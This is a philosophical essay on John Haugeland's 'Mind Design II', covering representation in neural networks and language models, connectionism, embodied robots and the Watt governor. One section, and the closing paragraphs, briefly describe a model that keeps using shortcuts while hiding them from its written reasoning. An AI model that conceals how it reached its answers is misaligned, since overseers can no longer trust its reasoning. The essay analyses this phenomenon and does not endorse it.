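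The researchers averaged the model's activations separately for each count of characters in the line so far. The averages lay along a curve, with neighbouring counts at neighbouring points, and six dimensions accounted for about 95% of the variation. The curve ripples through these dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without giving every count its own dimension. The model rotates this curve against a similar one for the width of the line to find how much room is left, then compares that room with the length of the next word. Changing the activations changed where the model broke the line, and certain strings of characters made it miscount.

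These states do well on Haugeland's test for representation. No single token gives the count, so an inner state stands in for it and guides the line break, and other points on the curve stand for other counts. The miscounts show that the state can also misrepresent the count, a kind of error that was hard to make sense of in the case of skills.

Haugeland's criterion does not make the curve a picture of the line, even though the order of the points on the curve matches the order of the counts. The criterion concerns what a single representation represents, whereas the curve shows how the whole scheme is organised. At any moment the model's activation is at one point on the curve, and that point represents one count. The silhouette of the Earth, by contrast, contains 49 values at once and represents how they vary. Written numerals are also a highly organised scheme, but "54" is not a picture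 of anything. Greenberg, however, could well call the curve a picture, since a uniform rule seems to connect points with counts, as on the first of his dials.

That doesn't make the state name-like either. Its content might be the number 54, which is an absolute element, or a position relative to the start of the line, which sounds more like an element of a map. Both interpretations fit the same curve and line breaks. The shape doesn't even determine the subject matter, since twelve states in a ring could represent the months, the hours on a clock or the notes of the chromatic scale.

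Robert Cummins would give geometry a larger role, because he holds that the form of a mental representation determines its content by resemblance. Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, argues that not every representation has to resemble what it represents, partly because representations must also capture abstract properties and keep track of change. The ring of twelve states is a problem for Cummins too, because it resembles the months and the hours equally well.

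Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, looks outside the representation for what is missing. He argues that content in a connectionist network depends both on its inputs and outputs and on the circumstances in which the representation developed. This gives a good reason to say that the curve in Haiku is about characters, since training on text produced it and the model uses it to break lines. In later work, Shea also explains why the order of the points can matter without making them a picture. Organised families of representations can interact in useful computations such as addition, even where the organisation doesn't represent anything. Rotating one curve against another to find the remaining room looks like an example of this.

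### Weights or activations?

Browning applies Haugeland's genera directly to deep learning. He does so again in an essay with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, republished by Imminent, which describes the distributed knowledge in trained networks as know-how and muscle memory. But a network might represent things in its weights or in its activations, and the proposal about skills suits the weights much better. Haiku's weights determine how it counts, while its activations carry the current count. If anything in the model has know-how as its content, the weights do, and the activations may have more familiar kinds of content.

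Philosophers disagree about where to look for representations in a network. For Shea, a representation is a pattern of activation across a whole layer. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie look for representational structure in the weights. Simms calls their view "Weight State Semantics" and asks whether we should be suspicious of it.

The four weights in the small matrix give one reason for suspicion. We built them from the cues (1, 1) and (1, −1), but they also turn (1, 0) into (2, 3) and (0, 1) into (1, −2). Building the matrix from that second pair would have given the same weights. So the weights by themselves don't determine which two associations they store, and we have to look at how they were trained, as we would expect from Shea's account.

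Haugeland's suggestion avoids this difficulty. The two ways of building the matrix use different associations but produce the same output for every possible cue. If the content of the weights is the whole skill rather than a list of stored items, the weights do determine that content. It remains doubtful whether they represent the skill or simply give it to the network.

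## Connectionist, embodied and dynamical AI in "Mind Design II"

In "What Is Mind Design?", written in 1996, Haugeland compared whole approaches to building a mind instead of kinds of representation. New-fangled AI (NFAI) is a broad label, and the approaches it covers may have little in common. Varol Akman, who reviewed *Mind Design II* in 1998, called NFAI an umbrella term and thought some readers would find the book's heavy emphasis on connectionism unwarranted. Haugeland was fairly unenthusiastic about connectionism in his own chapter.

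### What networks were good at

Haugeland thought that networks were good at detecting similarity, recognising things and completing patterns. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, −2), which turned the cue (1, 1) into (3, 1), gives an idea of why. If we change the cue slightly, to (1, 0.8), the output is (2.8, 1.4). This is far closer to (3, 1) than to the other stored output, (1, 5), and the matrix produces it without a search for the nearest match.

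Haugeland wrote that networks were poor at syntax, but he added "(so far?)". A system that treats similar inputs alike may well confuse "The dog chased the cat" with "The cat chased the dog", because the two sentences contain the same words.

He also pointed out that networks are not essentially digital. A chess piece is on one square or another, and it doesn't matter if it stands slightly off centre, whereas an activation can take any value in a range and small differences may count. So a computer that runs a network only simulates it, much as it might simulate a storm. The computer does manipulate symbols, but they are numerals for weights and activations, not the symbols for boxes and pens that GOFAI needs. (Present-day language models are digital at the edges, since they take in and put out tokens from a fixed list.)

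If a network has no symbols, there is nothing in it to translate, so the semantic interpretation that worked for the letter game won't work here. Haugeland concluded that any beliefs a network has must come from intentional interpretation, in which we attribute beliefs and desires to the system as a whole because its behaviour then forms a consistently rational pattern. When a driver stops at an empty crossing, we say that she believes the light is red and wants to avoid a fine, without needing to know where in her head these states are.

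The approach is close to that of Dennett, whose essay "True Believers" Haugeland reprinted in the book. It has to avoid attributing beliefs too freely. Akman recounts John McCarthy's suggestion that even a thermostat has beliefs, and at any moment believes that the room is too hot, too cold or fine. But three beliefs make a very simple pattern, and we would lose nothing by describing the switch instead.

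In another chapter of *Mind Design II*, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argue that if certain connectionist models are right about us, beliefs don't exist. We ordinarily treat beliefs as separate causes of behaviour. A man who believes that the kitchen is warm and that there is beer in it may go there only because of his belief about the beer. If the same weights store both beliefs, it is hard to see how only one of them could be the cause. Intentional interpretation avoids the conclusion that beliefs don't exist, since it only requires the man's behaviour to fit a rational pattern. However, both beliefs fit the pattern, so we can't use it to determine which one caused him to go.

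### A network that implements symbols

A network could also contain symbols. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each with a weight of −1, and produce 1 if its total is above −1.5 and 0 otherwise. It produces 0 only when both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. Engineers can build all the logic of a digital computer from NAND gates, so somebody could wire up a network that runs a GOFAI program. Haugeland thought GOFAI would then be the real account of that system's mind. The network would explain how the symbols were implemented, as transistors do in an ordinary computer.

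Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn went much further in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which Haugeland included in shortened form. They argued that the usual case for connectionism is coherent only if networks implement symbol systems. Their main evidence was systematicity, which means that anyone who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if thoughts, like sentences, are built from parts, since both thoughts have the same three parts. A network without such parts might be able to think the first thought but not the second.

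William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), mentions one of the connectionists' replies. Van Gelder, drawing on work by Paul Smolensky and Jordan Pollack, argued that a representation can have parts implicitly, without containing them as separate pieces. We can adapt the small matrix to show how. Let (3, 1) be the code for John and (1, 5) the code for Mary. The cue (1, 1) retrieves the one who loves, and the cue (1, −1) retrieves the one who is loved.

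```
John loves Mary        Mary loves John

   2     1                2    −1
   3    −2                3     2
```

In the second matrix, the cue (1, 1) gives 2 − 1 = 1 and 3 + 2 = 5, which is Mary, and the cue (1, −1) gives (3, 1), which is John. No single weight stands for Mary or John. But the same procedure builds both matrices, so a system that can use the procedure for one thought can use it for the other.

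This meets only half of the challenge. Many networks don't use this procedure, so it doesn't explain why minds are *always* systematic, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know. They could also call the matrix just another way of implementing symbols. Andy Clark's chapter in *Mind Design II* suggests why that objection is hard to settle. According to Akman, Clark argues that whether a symbol is present depends on the processor. A system that can apply the cue (1, 1) will find John in the matrix, while a system that can only read the weights one at a time won't.

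Haugeland's verdict on syntax, at least, no longer holds. Today's networks write working computer programs and proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check mathematics. Lean is an especially strict test of syntax because it accepts a proof only if every step follows its rules, so a formula that merely resembles the right one is not enough.

We can't tell from a correct proof how the network produced it. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that a system that handles formal structure this well must have learned to implement symbols, and their opponents could say that something like the matrices is enough. Researchers would have to look inside the network to decide between them. Lean, by contrast, is as clear a case of symbol manipulation as the letter game.

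### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Haugeland also required, on page 19 of the chapter, that the steps in reasoning actually produce the answer. If a student copies an answer from a neighbour and then makes up some working, the working may be faultless, but it isn't how the student got the answer. A GOFAI system meets this condition by design, since it can reach its conclusion only by manipulating symbols.

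Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text doesn't automatically meet the condition. If engineers penalise a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by continuing to take them without mentioning them.

So a model's written reasoning can make sense and yet omit a step that mattered. The written steps may still affect the answer, because a model takes its own text back in as input, and in a long calculation it may well depend on results it wrote down earlier. One way to find out is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Reading the text can't show this, since semantic interpretation can establish at most that the symbols make sense together.

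### The key and the lock

Researchers in both GOFAI and connectionism look for intelligence inside the head. In embodied AI, another kind of NFAI, they study how a body and its surroundings work together. Haugeland illustrated this with a robot that has to put a key into a lock. One way to build the robot is to have it measure the positions of the key and keyhole, calculate a path accurate to a fraction of a millimetre, and move its hand along that path. Another is to give the hand some play, so that the robot only has to bring the key roughly to the right place and the sides of the keyhole guide it in.

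The second robot doesn't represent the key's exact alignment and doesn't need to, because the lock aligns the key. In terms of Haugeland's three-part test, the robot can rely on the relevant feature being present. But this holds only for the last centimetre or so. If the key is in a drawer in another room, the robot needs something to stand in for it.

Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, went much further in "Intelligence without Representation", also in *Mind Design II*. He built his robots in layers, each of which connects sensing to movement by itself. In one robot, the lowest layer avoids collisions. Every second it takes new sonar readings and treats each object as if it repelled the robot with a force that falls off with the square of the distance. A second layer makes the robot wander by choosing a new direction every ten seconds or so, and a third sends it towards distant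 places. The robot has no central model of the room, because Brooks preferred to "use the world as its own model".

On Haugeland's test, the sonar readings probably aren't representations, even though the robot acts on each set until the next arrives, because the obstacles are there all along and keep producing new readings. The third layer is harder to describe without representation. It has to bring the robot back on course after the lowest layer has steered it around an obstacle, so it must keep track of where the robot was heading, even though the robot may by then be facing another way.

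Brooks might not have minded, since Akman quotes his disclaimer that the work rested "purely on engineering considerations" and that philosophers could use it on any side. *Mind Design III* keeps Brooks's chapter and prints it directly after Haugeland's own essay "Mind Embodied and Embedded".

### A steam engine's governor

The last chapter of *Mind Design II* is van Gelder's "Dynamics and Cognition". Its central claim is that cognitive systems are dynamical systems, whose states evolve continuously, rather than computers. Van Gelder's model for such a system is the centrifugal governor, which James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a constant speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle that has two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows, the arms drop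 and the valve opens.

A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating a correction, adjusting the valve and starting again. The governor does none of this in sequence. An equation describes how its arms move:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, n is a gearing constant, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction. The first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction, which stops the arms from swinging back and forth forever. A second equation gives the change in engine speed, which depends on the valve and therefore on θ, so the arm angle and the engine speed are always affecting each other.

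Suppose that the arms are 0.49 metres long and n is 1, so that g/l is 20. When the arms are steady, cos θ = 20/ω². They settle at about 37 degrees at 48 turns a minute (5 radians per second), and at about 60 degrees at 60 turns a minute. Suppose the engine is running steadily at 48 turns a minute when somebody disconnects a heavy load, and its speed jumps to 60. At that moment the arms are still at 37 degrees, the steady angle for the old speed, and they accelerate outward at about 7 radians per second squared.

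Van Gelder gave four reasons to reject the view that the angle represents the engine's speed, and Bechtel answered each of them.

| Van Gelder | Bechtel |
|---|---|
| Standard explanations of the governor never mention representation. | They don't use the word, but they do say that the arms respond to the speed and that the valve responds to the arms. |
| A mere correlation between angle and speed would not make one represent the other. | True, but the valve also uses the angle, and Watt designed the device so that it would. |
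| There isn't even a proper correlation, because the angle lags behind the speed. | A representation can be late or wrong. A radiation alarm that has only ever given false alarms still represents leaks. |
| Angle and speed determine each other continuously, which is too subtle a relation for "represents" to capture. | One thing can stand in for another and also help to change it. |

Bechtel adapted the alarm example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. His own best point is that Watt added the arms because the valve can't respond directly to how fast a wheel is turning. The arms put the speed into a form that can move the valve.

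Bechtel's account may count too many things as representations. Tonneau's *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), a review of William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), retells Ramsey's example of the firing pin in a gun. The pin carries the effect of the trigger to the cartridge, and the gunsmith put it there for that purpose, but it doesn't represent anything. Bechtel could answer that the pin does only one thing, while the arms have a range of angles for a range of speeds (though with the numbers above, they hang straight down below about 43 turns a minute). This answer brings in something like Haugeland's requirement of a general scheme.

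The governor does well on that requirement but fails Haugeland's test as a whole. The test also requires that the system have to deal with something it can't rely on being present, and the engine is always connected to the spindle. In this respect the governor is like the plant that follows the sun. By contrast, a governor that opened the valve a minute before a scheduled increase in load would need something to stand in for a load that wasn't there yet.

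Van Gelder could therefore have used a much shorter argument. His definition of representation follows Haugeland's, but the version Bechtel quotes includes standing in and "some general representational scheme" and has no condition about absence. Without that condition, Bechtel has the stronger argument, and the governor would also satisfy Clark's looser proposal, which requires only a system of states with the function of carrying a certain kind of information. Tonneau thinks van Gelder and Bechtel were probably using different conceptions of representation, which seems right. The difference still matters because many states in the brain and in neural networks are more like the governor's arms than like a map of somewhere else.

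Anthony Chemero, in *Anti-representationalism and the dynamical stance* (2000), separated two claims that opponents of representation tend to treat as one. The first is that cognitive systems contain no representations, and Chemero gave reasons to think it false. The second is that once we have the equations for a system, talk of representation may add nothing to the explanation. For the governor, I think it adds something modest. If an engineer replaced the arms with an electric sensor, the equation would no longer apply, but the valve would still depend on a part that registers the speed.

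Ramsey thought that most of NFAI would be better off without the notion of representation. He borrowed Haugeland's label in *Demands on a representational theory*, the book's opening chapter, and compared representations to the celestial spheres of ancient astronomy. The spheres had explained how the stars kept their places as they circled the Earth. Copernicus no longer needed them for that, since on his theory the Earth turned and the stars stood still, but he kept them anyway. Ramsey argued that researchers have similarly carried the notion of representation over from GOFAI, where symbols have a real explanatory role, into theories where it has little use. He also objected to the idea that a system tacitly represents its know-how, because by that standard a photocopier knows how to collate papers. This objection counts against Haugeland's suggestion about distributed representations and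 skills.

### What it takes to understand something

Haugeland ended the chapter with a complaint about GOFAI and NFAI alike, which was that neither took understanding seriously. He imagined a system that distinguishes between things as it deals with them, and said that it understands them to the extent that it does the following:

1. It takes responsibility for applying its concepts correctly.
2. It takes responsibility for whether the concepts themselves are adequate to the world.
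3. It takes a firm stand on what can and cannot happen.

Imagine someone counting people in and out of an empty room. Twelve go in and thirteen come out. Someone who merely counts would record both numbers, but someone who understands counting takes a firm stand on what is possible, which rules this result out, and so looks for a mistake in the count. If the same thing happens every day and there is never a mistake, then the counter is wrong about the room, which may have a second door, or about what counts as a person going in, since some might be babies carried in slings.

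By this standard, Haugeland thought, no machine yet understood anything, and neither did any animal. They therefore had no beliefs in the strict sense either, so the beliefs we ascribe to a network by intentional interpretation are beliefs only in a weaker sense. He stressed that this was an empirical observation about the situation at the time, and that he knew of no barrier in principle.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith took up these ideas in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which predates the current language models. He called what deep learning systems do "reckoning" and contrasted it with judgment, which requires a commitment to the world that the system's representations are about. Like Haugeland, he thought that the machines of his day lacked this commitment.

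Current models are harder to judge. A model that rewrites a proof after Lean rejects it does something that resembles looking for a mistake. But Lean enforces the standard, and a model that corrected itself only when a checker objected would not be taking much responsibility. A model that hid its shortcuts would be taking even less, but that may not show that it lacks understanding, since we don't usually say that a student who hides his cheating fails to understand the exam.

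Responsibility for the concepts themselves is the hardest of the three for a model in ordinary use. Its weights are fixed, so if it learned bad distinctions in training, it can note the problem in its text and try to work around it, but the engineers do the retraining. A system that retrained itself when its concepts kept failing would come closer to taking this responsibility. A fairer test of the other two would be to give a model results that cannot all be true, with no checker and no hint that anything is wrong, and see whether it stops to find the mistake.
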